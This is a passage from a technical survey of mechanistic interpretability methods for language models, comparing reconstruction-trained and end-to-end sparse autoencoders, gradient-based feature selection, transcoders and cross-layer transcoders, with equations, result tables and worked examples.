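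One reply to the giraffe example was that language models, unlike the drawing network, perform many tasks but only a few at a time, so their activity is sparse across tasks even if the code for each task is not. A dictionary of limited size also has to cover all the tasks. If there are 500 tasks, each with 50 underlying variables and 1,000 common combinations, the variables take up 25,000 dictionary elements and the combinations 500,000. An SAE with 46,080 elements, like the one Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, would have room for the variables but not the combinations.

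This is a good reason to expect SAEs for language models to sometimes recover the underlying variables. But the pressure comes from the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, and a larger dictionary reduces it without any change to the network.

### How much the later layers can add

Several commenters on the Apollo Research post accepted its examples but not its pessimism. One argued that a single layer is still a very good place to start, since its activations form a relatively simple space that contains everything the network needs for its prediction. Another noted that SAEs can sometimes find groups of features that act compositionally, particularly where the features form a hierarchy, but doubted that this would work in general. The reply was that the post claims an SAE trained on one layer cannot show whether the network uses composed or compositional features, not that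 SAEs find only composed ones.

A more fundamental objection is that the choice of units may matter less than the post supposes. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red in the example, so a researcher with these two features can still work out how redness affects later layers. On this view, an SAE that finds recognizable concepts has mostly succeeded, even if it divides them differently from the network. Those defending the post replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons. Neurons describe the activations with no error, and a researcher could in principle study the later layers to learn how to combine them into the right features, but the decomposition was supposed to do that.

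The response is right that recoverability is too low a standard, but it undervalues interpretability. A person who starts from "red square" can look for redness, but a person given a list of neuron values may not know what to look for. So SAE features could be useful intermediate descriptions even if they aren't features of the model.

Gradients are one way to account for the later layers, and they also distinguish the two colour-and-shape networks described above. In the network with a neuron for red, the gradient of that neuron's output points along red for every object. In the network with a neuron for red circles, the gradient points along red and circle together when the object is a red circle. For other objects it is zero, or undefined if the neuron is exactly at its threshold.

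*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides evidence from a real language model. It studies a probe, a tool fitted to read a property off a network's activations. Probes were popular well before SAEs, and Barez and colleagues take from them the lesson that researchers must consider carefully what the presence of information in a network shows. In the 2026 study, removing the probe's direction from the residual stream at layer 20 changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of the test statements. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe, from an SAE with 16,384, changed it on 6.8%. Removing 16 features that were both aligned with the probe and sensitive according to the gradient changed it on 12.1%, and removing 16 random features changed it on 0.7%.

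Information about the later layers thus helped identify features that mattered for behaviour. We should expect some advantage, because the gradient measures sensitivity to small changes and the test measures the effect of larger ones. The experiment also selected features from a finished dictionary, so it didn't test whether a dictionary trained with gradients would contain better ones.

Training with such information may be difficult. A contributor to the discussion, working in a different setting from SAE training, found gradient-based measures of a feature's effect brittle and hard to optimize for sparsity. Gradients are also less informative in deep networks than in the x² example, where the output weights are the same for every input. A deep network's gradient changes with the input and describes only the effect of small changes.

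The Apollo Research post lists transcoders and the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues among the methods that use more information about the network. It presents decomposing the weights as a more radical alternative. But it expresses doubt that the standard version of any public technique could handle all four of its examples.

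## End-to-end dictionaries: preserving the network's output

In 2024, Braun and colleagues made a dictionary depend directly on the later layers by using those layers in its training. They argued that reconstruction training optimizes for the wrong goal, because an SAE with a limited number of features may use many of them to represent activity that hardly affects the network's predictions. They wanted the features to be functionally important, meaning that they matter for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. By this definition, a feature's functional importance depends on the body of text on which it is measured.

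Later measurements support the premise that errors of equal size can have very different effects. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, moved the outputs of MLP layers in random directions and found that the size of the movement correlated only weakly with the change in prediction loss. The effect could vary by three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a related result in two dimensions. If the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one SAE might return (½, 0) and (0, 1), and another (1, 0) and (0, ½). Both use one active feature at a time and have a total squared error of ¼, but if the later layers depend only on the first coordinate, only the first SAE distorts the output.

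### Training through the frozen network

End-to-end training repeats the following steps on many texts.

1. Run the original network and record its output probabilities.
2. Pass the activation x at the chosen layer through the SAE to get x̂.
3. Put x̂ in place of x, run the remaining layers, and record the new output probabilities.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two outputs and add the sparsity penalty.
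5. Adjust the SAE's weights to lower this total, leaving the network's own weights frozen.

Freezing the network matters because the aim is to explain that network. Braun and colleagues note that an earlier method, which trained a similar codebook on the output, had to retrain the network along with the codebook to perform adequately.

They compare three losses. S is the sum of the feature strengths, l is the layer with the SAE, and L is the number of layers. For a later layer k, x_k is the original activation and x̂_k is the activation after the substitution.

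Reconstruction-trained: ‖x − x̂‖² + λS

End-to-end: KL + λS

End-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL + λS + β/(L − l) · Σ ‖x_k − x̂_k‖², summed over k from l + 1 to L − 1

An SAE might preserve the network's output while changing how the later layers compute it. For example, it might exploit a transformation in a later layer that the network normally doesn't use, or uses for something else. The third loss makes this less likely by penalizing errors in the later layers' activations. It still has no error term for the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop activity there that has no function.

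### Fewer features for the same performance

The main experiment used the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6, counting layers from zero. Each SAE started with 46,080 dictionary elements and trained on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens. Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and training settings to suit the reconstruction-trained SAE and reused them for the other two, so the tuning did not favour their own method.

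They measured performance by cross-entropy loss, the average negative log of the probability the network gives to the actual next token. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on their evaluation texts. They then picked three SAEs that raise this loss by similar amounts.

| SAE | L0 | Live features | Rise in loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction-trained | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
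| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

A rise of 0.145 in loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls to about 86.5% of its former value. The two end-to-end SAEs perform as well or slightly better with roughly half as many active features or fewer. At similar sparsity, a reconstruction-trained SAE with an L0 of 42.8 raised the loss by 0.228, while an end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 39.7 raised it by 0.099. Using more computation for the reconstruction-trained SAE, through either a dictionary of 76,800 elements or twice as much training text, didn't noticeably improve its balance of sparsity and performance.

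The counts of live features are harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of live features in every type of SAE, up to a limit with little loss in performance. The SAE with only 15,000 live features also had much larger gradients during training than the other two, so its low count may be partly due to the training settings rather than its target.

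In the interpretability test, one language model wrote an explanation of each feature from five texts that activated it strongly, and another predicted the feature's activity from the explanation. The test covered about 200 features per SAE. Between SAEs with similar L0, the scores of the reconstruction-trained and downstream versions did not differ significantly. Between SAEs with similar performance, the downstream version scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. SAEs trained only on the output, without the downstream term, may be less interpretable. In the study by Olmo and colleagues, three human raters judged the features of such SAEs slightly less interpretable than those of reconstruction-trained SAEs.

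### The same output by another route

Without the downstream term, the end-to-end SAE produced much larger errors than the reconstruction-trained SAE in every later layer, even though the final predictions were about equally good. One cause is that the end-to-end SAE shrank the activations. At layer 6, excluding the first token, its output was on average only 31% as long as the original activation. Each later part of a transformer rescales the residual stream before using it, so the next layer can still receive nearly the same input. But that layer then adds its result to a vector less than a third as long, which makes its contribution about three times as large relative to what was already in the stream.

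The features also varied between training runs. Braun and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different random seeds, which set both the initial weights and the sample of text. The two end-to-end SAEs in a pair reached similar loss and sparsity but learned quite different features. Reconstruction-trained SAEs and those with the downstream term were much more consistent. Reconstruction-trained SAEs are not always consistent, however. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of their features with a match across seeds fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionaries grew from 512 to 32,768 elements.

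A small example shows how two dictionaries can disagree about the features and agree on every output. Let a and b be two clues that a text is in French, such as an accented letter and a French word. Each is 0 or 1, and the later layers compute

min(1, a + b)

so that either clue is enough. One SAE uses the codes a and ReLU(b − a). When both clues are present, it returns (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), and the output is still 1. A second SAE uses ReLU(a − b) and b, and returns (0, 1). Both give the correct output in all four cases, and neither ever has more than one active feature. Nothing in the output favours one over the other.

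The downstream term can settle such cases because a missing clue usually stays missing from the residual stream in later layers, and each of those layers adds to the penalty. In the experiment, the term brought the errors in later layers close to those of the reconstruction-trained SAE, made the features stable across seeds, and kept most of the gain in sparsity. The repair was partial, since the SAE's output at layer 6 still had just 56% of the original length.

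But the downstream term also brings back some of what end-to-end training was meant to remove. Suppose the activation had a third number that no later layer uses. The residual stream would still carry it forward, as it does the French clues, so an SAE that dropped it would be penalized in the same way. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage features that are less functionally important. The dictionary has to account for both the output and the later activations, including anything in them that the network doesn't use.

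### A direction the network can do without

The clearest case of a useless direction is in an appendix on layer 10, where Braun and colleagues plotted the features of both kinds of SAE on a two-dimensional map that places similar directions close together. One region held 593 features from the reconstruction-trained SAE and only 2 from the SAE with the downstream term. The 593 features had no obvious common theme, but they all pointed partly away from the first principal component of the activations.

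The reconstruction-trained SAE preserved the activations' values along this direction, but the downstream version did so only at the first token of each text. At other positions, the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was 0.262. To test whether the network used these values, the researchers replaced them, everywhere except at the first token, with values from another text. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, smaller than for any of the other 29 leading principal components they tested, so the network barely used the exact values that the reconstruction-trained SAE had learned to reproduce.

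This is good evidence that reconstruction training can preserve activity with almost no function, but the case is limited. The 593 features are under 2% of that SAE's roughly 33,000 live features, and a feature that points partly away from a useless direction may still be useful. The researchers had also set β to 0.05 at layer 10, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6, so the downstream term was weakest at the layer where they found the dropped direction. That direction is almost the same as the direction of the extremely large activations GPT-2 small produces at the first position, so it looks more like a peculiarity of the network than a regularity of the text.

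### What the extra features were

Braun and colleagues conclude that reconstruction-trained SAEs capture information about the structure of the dataset that is not the most useful for explaining the network's algorithm. Their main evidence is that end-to-end SAEs need fewer features. This shows that the larger set was unnecessary for predicting the output, but a feature can be unnecessary for several reasons other than being about the data.

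In feature splitting, a larger or sparser dictionary divides one feature into several more specific ones. On the map for layer 6, the downstream SAE had features for "by" and "from" that were active in many contexts, while the reconstruction-trained SAE had separate features for "led by", "stop by", "killed by" and others. Another region held 67 features from the reconstruction-trained SAE and 3 from the downstream SAE, for places where a new sentence might begin with a word like "However". One of the 67 responded to full stops in baking recipes, where "Then" is a likely continuation. This is a pattern in the data, but a language model could also use it to predict the next word.

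Feature splitting can explain a larger dictionary more easily than it can explain a higher L0. If ten specific features replace one general feature and only one of the ten is active at a time, L0 stays the same. End-to-end SAEs also split features. For example, the downstream SAE had 48 features in a region for document boundaries, where the reconstruction-trained SAE had 2. Olmo and colleagues compared features that had a close neighbour in the same dictionary with features that had none. In end-to-end SAEs, the loss was about 1.5 times as sensitive to the directions of features with a close neighbour as to those of the others, compared with about 1.1 times in reconstruction-trained SAEs. They used only 30 features from each group, so these ratios are rough, but the results suggest that end-to-end training moves splitting to directions where the output is sensitive.

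Redundancy can explain the higher L0. In the French example, a dictionary with one feature per clue activates both features when both clues are present, whereas the output-trained SAEs activate one. The extra feature reflects more than the dataset, because the later layers use both clues and depend on the second whenever the first is absent. The output-trained SAEs leave out a clue that makes no difference to the answer when the other is present.

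Some evidence favours the stronger conclusion. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) studied models of artificial languages and found that most features from standard SAEs had no causal effect on the model's computation. By contrast, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that when SAEs grow at a fixed L0, their reconstruction error and KL divergence fall together along a power law. Reconstruction is then an indirect goal rather than the wrong one, since better reconstructions also preserve the output better. But the power law doesn't show that they do so with as few features as possible, and Braun and colleagues dispute that they do.

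### Training on the test

Before end-to-end training, researchers used the rise in cross-entropy loss to evaluate SAEs trained on a different objective. End-to-end training optimizes this measure, or something close to it, which raises the concern, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues raise this concern themselves and reply that mechanistic interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize quantities that directly represent this.

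The reply gives a good reason to want a low KL divergence, but once a dictionary has been trained to lower it, it is no longer an independent check. Errors in later layers and differences between seeds, neither of which was part of the loss, revealed the weakness of pure end-to-end training. Adding the downstream term made the later-layer errors a training target as well. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, treats a good balance of sparsity and preserved performance as "necessary but not sufficient".

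Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, ran another independent test on the layer 6 SAEs of Braun and colleagues. They chose features that were live but inactive in a given text, added each feature's direction to the activations at increasing lengths, and measured how much the output changed. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the features of the pure end-to-end SAE had the smallest average effect, although one would expect functionally important features to have a large effect. At short lengths, features from the reconstruction-trained SAE also had more effect than those from the downstream version, but the difference shrank at greater lengths.

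Lee and Heimersheim suspect that this is because pure end-to-end features spread more evenly over all directions, including many to which the network is less sensitive. They also caution that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison. The test also differs from the end-to-end training objective, which requires the active features together to preserve the output on the texts where they occur. The test instead adds a single feature to a text where it was absent. A dictionary can therefore meet the training objective well even if adding one of its features in this way changes the output only slightly.

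A feature's functional importance also depends on how the loss is averaged. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and leaving it out raises the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss rises by only 0.00002, compared with a rise of about 0.14 for the SAEs in the table, so end-to-end training gives almost no reason to keep the feature. Yet a safety researcher looking for rare behaviour might care about it more than any other. Importance depends on which predictions are measured, too. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trained two SAEs purely on KL divergence for comparison with its own method, one on the predictions at the tokens whose activations the SAE replaced and the other on the predictions at later tokens. A feature that affects only later predictions would be important only under the second objective.

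### Using gradients to choose the active features

Olmo and colleagues looked for a middle course, in which the SAE still trains on reconstruction error but takes account of the output when it selects features. Their starting point was the TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest entries of its code, sets the rest to zero and so needs no sparsity penalty. Their gradient SAE ranks the entries by a different score. If z_i is the strength of feature i, d_i its direction, and g the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the activation, the score is

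z_i + γ z_i |d_i · g|

The product z_i |d_i · g| estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were switched off, and γ weights this estimate. With γ = 100,000, the value they used, a feature of strength 3 scores 3 if the loss is insensitive to it. A feature of strength 1 with |d_i · g| = 0.00004 scores 1 + 4 = 5, so it is kept first.

Olmo and colleagues tested this mainly on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 15,360 elements. Gradient SAEs raised the loss slightly less than TopK SAEs of the same sparsity. The two differed more when the researchers added single features to the activations. On average, gradient SAE features raised the probability of the tokens they pointed towards more than five times as much as TopK features did, and they disturbed other tokens less. The averages differed because fewer gradient SAE features had no effect, while the most influential features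 of both kinds were about equally strong. The researchers take this as a sign that the method hadn't produced artificially powerful directions.

The method uses the later layers through the gradient of the loss, which depends on which token actually comes next. Two texts that are identical up to and including some word but then diverge can therefore get different active features at that word, even though the network's activation there is the same. The features may still be good, but which ones are active partly reflects information the network didn't have at that point.

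### Larger models and short fine-tuning

The 2024 experiments used GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. In larger models, inserting an SAE can degrade performance substantially. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a case in which GPT-4 with an SAE inserted performed like a model trained with a tenth of the computation. They trained TopK and end-to-end SAEs with an L0 of 64 on two newer models. On Gemma-2-2B, the TopK SAE reached a loss of 2.60 after 59 hours but never reached 2.59, while the end-to-end SAE reached 2.57 after 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE reached 2.67, while the TopK SAE never got as low as 2.73. End-to-end training thus kept its advantage in models at least about ten times the size of GPT-2 small, but it took considerably longer.

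Chen and colleagues then narrowed the gap by keeping a trained SAE fixed and training small corrections to the network around it, so that the output with the SAE inserted came closer to the original. On a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, they corrected only the layers after the SAE, which removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss. The SAE's features and their activity on a given text stayed the same. So a large rise in loss doesn't by itself show that a dictionary has the wrong features. The later layers may instead work poorly with the way the SAE combines them. However, the corrected layers might also compute something new, and a dictionary that needs them is no longer being tested against the original network.

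Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, kept the network fixed and fine-tuned the SAE. His SAEs trained on reconstruction for 475 million tokens and then on a mixed loss for the last 25 million:

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

He recalculated α for every batch so that both terms had the same size. This short final stage removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat a full run on the mixed loss with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse than the full run.

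These results weaken the case that the extra loss came mainly from features about the dataset. An SAE that had spent 95% of its training on reconstruction caught up after a brief adjustment, with no more active features than before. Karvonen also found that several different corrections each reduced the loss but added little when combined, and that more than half of the benefit remained when he restricted the change in the SAE's weights to a very simple form. He infers that reconstruction-trained SAEs share an easily corrected source of error. The exception is at 20 features, where the original argument should apply most strongly because each wasted feature is a larger share of the total. Karvonen thinks that more data or a different learning rate might have closed that gap too.

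Karvonen's loss also differs from both end-to-end losses of 2024 by keeping the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. Braun and colleagues had left this term out so that the SAE could discard unused activity, which Karvonen's loss again penalizes. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, the loss on held-out text was virtually the same, but the reconstructions got much worse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) includes a more restricted version of the mixed training as a control, changing only the decoder. The same features therefore respond to the same inputs as before, and the output can improve only through changes in the directions those features add.

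SAEs with nearly equal loss can still contain different features. On *SAEBench*, SAEs that Karvonen had trained on the mixed loss from the start scored notably lower on several tests than those trained mostly on reconstruction. One of these tests measures whether intervening on features can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. He suggests that the cause may be the order of the data, because end-to-end training has to process whole texts and cannot shuffle activations from different ones. However, the scores hardly changed when he fine-tuned on 32 texts at a time instead of 2. He also suggests that end-to-end features may be more faithful to the network's computation in ways the tests don't measure. The tests score features against concepts that people chose in advance, so a feature could score low even if the network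 uses it.

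## Transcoders: imitating a layer

An SAE describes the network's state at one place, whichever loss it was trained with. To explain how the network gets from one state to the next, a researcher has to connect the features below an MLP with those above it, which is difficult with SAEs. Transcoders learn to produce an MLP's output from its input, so the dictionary includes the step through the layer.

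### Connecting features across an MLP

Suppose an SAE below an MLP has a feature for Polish surnames, and changing that feature on one text switches off a feature in an SAE above the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses this example to show that such a test reveals little about other texts. On those, English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, or the Polish-surname feature might be active when the later one isn't.

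The difficulty comes from the non-linear function inside the MLP. Let p be the strength of the Polish-surname feature and q the strength of some other feature, and take a single neuron that computes

ReLU(p + 2q − 2)

At p = 1 and q = 0, the neuron outputs 0, and small changes in p have no effect. At p = 1 and q = 1, it outputs 1, and small changes in p change the output by the same amount. A standard way to attribute the later value to the earlier feature is to multiply the feature's strength by the rate at which the later value changes with it. This gives 0 for the first text and 1 for the second. An SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own threshold, so a researcher may have to account for all of them. Averaging over many texts gives a single number, but it doesn't show how much the connection mattered in any one text.

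### The transcoder's equations and loss

A transcoder is itself an MLP, but wider than the original and with few neurons active at a time. These neurons are its features. With x for the vector that enters the original MLP,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training lowers the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

A transcoder's encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty have the same form as an SAE's, but its error term is different. An SAE compares its output with its input x, whereas a transcoder compares its output with MLP(x). A transcoder feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, therefore determines what in the MLP's input activates the feature, while its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what the feature contributes to the MLP's output. In an SAE, both vectors relate to the same activation.

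Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed the same method in parallel in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They also discuss why the ReLU in a transcoder is acceptable when the non-linearity in an MLP is an obstacle, although the two have nearly the same architecture. They argue that the sparsity penalty gives the transcoder neurons that people can interpret. The non-linearity then acts on one interpretable feature at a time, and all the steps between features are linear.

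### A weight that doesn't depend on the input

These linear steps lead to a simple formula. Take feature j in the transcoder of a later layer, with encoder vector e_j and offset b_j, and let x′ be the vector that enters that layer's MLP. The feature's strength is

ReLU(e_j · x′ + b_j)

The vector x′ comes from the residual stream, so it is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the network have added. One of these terms is the output of an earlier MLP, which the transcoder for that layer approximates as

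MLP(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i. Taking the inner product of this sum with e_j gives one term for each earlier feature. The attribution of feature j to feature i is then

z_i (d_i · e_j)

Only the first factor, z_i, depends on the text. Anyone with the two transcoders can compute the second without running the network.

For example, suppose the later feature responds to surnames in general and has encoder vector (1, 0.5) and offset −2. An earlier feature for Polish surnames has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), and one for English surnames has (0.8, 0.6). Their products with the encoder vector are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so both kinds of surname promote the later feature about equally. If the Polish-surname feature has strength 3 and no other feature is active, it contributes 3, and the later feature has strength 3 − 2 = 1. Now add a third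 feature with decoder vector (−0.8, 0.6), whose product is −0.5. At strength 4, it contributes −2, and the later feature switches off. Ge and colleagues expect a feature's main contributor to activate it again on a different text unless other features with negative weights are also active.

Dunefsky and colleagues found a real case like this in GPT-2 small. Two features in layer 0 had the largest weights to one feature in layer 6. One responded to pieces of Eastern European surnames such as "kowski" and "chenko", and the other to English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". The researchers could label layer 0 features without looking at any text by taking the inner product of a feature's encoder vector with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one such feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers interpreted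 it as a feature for mainly Polish surnames, although "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

Researchers can therefore use the weights to answer questions about texts that nobody has run through the network, under some conditions. The derivation ignores the offsets and assumes that feature j is active. It also leaves out the rescaling before each MLP, which multiplies the weights by a factor that varies with the text. For information that moves between tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues extend the formula through the attention heads but treat the attention pattern as given, so the formula doesn't explain why the network attended to one token rather than another. Most importantly, the weight connects two transcoder features, so it describes the original network only on inputs where the transcoder's output is close to the MLP's. Training measures that closeness only on the training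 inputs.

### Early comparisons with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B (about 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters). They replaced an MLP's output with the output of either a transcoder or an SAE, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. At a given sparsity, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. This is a good result for transcoders, because the SAE receives the MLP's output and only has to reproduce it. But the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs.

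To compare interpretability, they took 50 random features from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs. They shuffled the features and judged each from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which dictionary it came from.

| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

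A difference of three features in 50 could easily be chance, and the researchers claim only that the transcoder and the SAE are about equally interpretable. Sixteen of the SAE's interpretable features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's.

They also tested whether they could work out what a feature does from the weights and attributions, before reading any of the texts that activate it. For a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the attributions led back to features for semicolons, an opening bracket, years and surnames, including the layer 6 surname feature described above. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is stronger evidence than an explanation written after looking at the examples, since a wrong guess would have been obvious.

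The main case study concerned prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. Earlier research had traced much of this behaviour to the neurons of the MLP in layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts of this form, kept only the k transcoder features or k neurons that varied most across them, and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, though even the full transcoder didn't recover all of it. These features suggest a simple account of the behaviour, in which each one responds to years in a certain range and promotes the years that follow.

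A year later, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reached a stronger conclusion about interpretability, as its title suggests, but found a cost. On Pythia-160M, ordinary transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs did. Its remedy, the skip transcoder, adds a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

Skip transcoders raised the loss less than SAEs did. However, their sparse features describe only the part of the MLP's output that the added term W_skip x does not capture, and the matrix W_skip has no sparsity constraint. An interpretation based on the features alone would therefore leave out some of the layer's computation.

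### Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

With one transcoder per layer, similar features often appear in several layers, which clutters any diagram of how features affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, therefore used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If z_k is the vector of feature strengths at layer k, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer l is

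ŷ_l = W_{1→l} z₁ + W_{2→l} z₂ + … + W_{l→l} z_l

Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A replacement model is the original network with transcoder reconstructions in place of its MLP outputs. The full version replaces every MLP output and runs the attention layers as usual. For the 18-layer model, the full replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts came from a varied sample, restricted to cases that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest predictions, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The models disagree partly because errors build up. The transcoder learned from the original network's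 activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that its own earlier reconstructions have altered.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model, in which they add back the reconstruction error at every layer and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors for that prompt. This model reproduces the original output exactly by construction, so a poor transcoder would also produce a match, only with larger error terms. They note that even an exact match doesn't guarantee that both models use the same mechanism.

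The local replacement model gives an attribution graph. Its nodes are features, tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and its edges come from the attribution formula. One example is the graph for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with an acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group".

In the graph for the output "DAG", three main paths lead to that output from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote their first letters. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour.

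Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the weights without any prompt, and often found them harder to interpret than the graphs because of interference. Interference can arise as in the earlier superposition example, where each pair of the three directions in a plane has an inner product of −½. This would count as a connection even between two features that never occur in the same text. The weights are the same for all inputs, but we need data to know which of them ever matter.

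Researchers outside Anthropic have since trained cross-layer transcoders too. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software that trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours with eight GPUs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applied the method to image models, where the reconstructions typically captured 89% to 95% of the variance.

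### An output that no later layer reads

McDougall and colleagues describe a transcoder as reconstructing the computation of an MLP. More exactly, a transcoder is trained to minimize the squared error between its output and the MLP's, given the input vectors that reach the layer when the network runs on the training texts. Matching those outputs doesn't establish whether the transcoder also copies the steps inside the layer.

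This target depends on the layer's weights, so a transcoder can distinguish the earlier example's networks A and B, which an SAE cannot do. Like the SAE, the transcoder receives the layer's inputs, but for the input (1, 0) it has to return (1, 0) in network A and (1, 0.8) in network B.

A transcoder can also discard anything in the input that doesn't affect MLP(x). It doesn't have to reproduce the MLP's neurons either. For the MLP that approximated x² with ten neurons, it only needs to match their weighted sum, so it doesn't need to represent the nine directions that have no effect on the output.

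But the loss takes no account of what happens after the layer. Let an MLP receive two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. It outputs

(ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂))

and the later layers read only the first output. Compare a transcoder for this MLP with an end-to-end SAE on its output, which trains on the KL divergence. Set λ = 0.1 and all offsets to zero, give each output its own feature, and ignore shrinkage. The average losses are:

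| | Transcoder | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both outputs | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Drops the unread output | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 |

A transcoder has a lower training loss if it reproduces the part of the layer's output that later layers don't use, whereas an end-to-end SAE has a lower loss if it leaves that part out, at least when the loss doesn't include the downstream reconstruction term.

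If the second output were ten times as large, omitting it would produce an average squared error of 50, compared with 0.5 for omitting the first. A transcoder with room for only one feature would then model the second output, even though the network uses only the first. Large outputs also cause problems in practice. *DifFRACT* (2026), which trained 32 transcoders on an image generator, found that the expected squared error would vary by a factor of about 170 across the model at equal reconstruction quality. Dividing each transcoder's error by the variance of its MLP's output largely corrected this. The correction puts the transcoders' errors on the same scale, but it doesn't identify which parts of an output the network uses.

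The MLP in the example computes the second number, so a description of the layer that leaves it out is incomplete. The end-to-end SAE correctly describes what affects the output, but it cannot describe everything the layer does.

### Adding the network's output to the loss

Several groups have combined the two objectives. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs and transcoders on a version of Karvonen's mixed loss,

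(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β)

where MSE is the squared error, α is Karvonen's scaling factor, and β sets the relative weight of the KL divergence. In the example above, with the same sparsity penalty added, dropping the unread output would cost 0.5/(1 + β) + 0.05, compared with 0.1 for keeping it. The transcoder would therefore keep it unless β were greater than 9. A mixed loss makes unused outputs less important without necessarily removing them.

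Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained transcoders at all 28 layers of a model together. Their aim was to describe what fine-tuning had changed when it turned Qwen2.5-Math-7B into a reasoning model, so each transcoder learned only the difference between the old and new MLPs:

MLP_old(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_new(x)

This is easier than imitating a whole MLP. With an average of only 0.1 active features per layer and token, the resulting model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 13.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% with the old MLPs and no transcoders.

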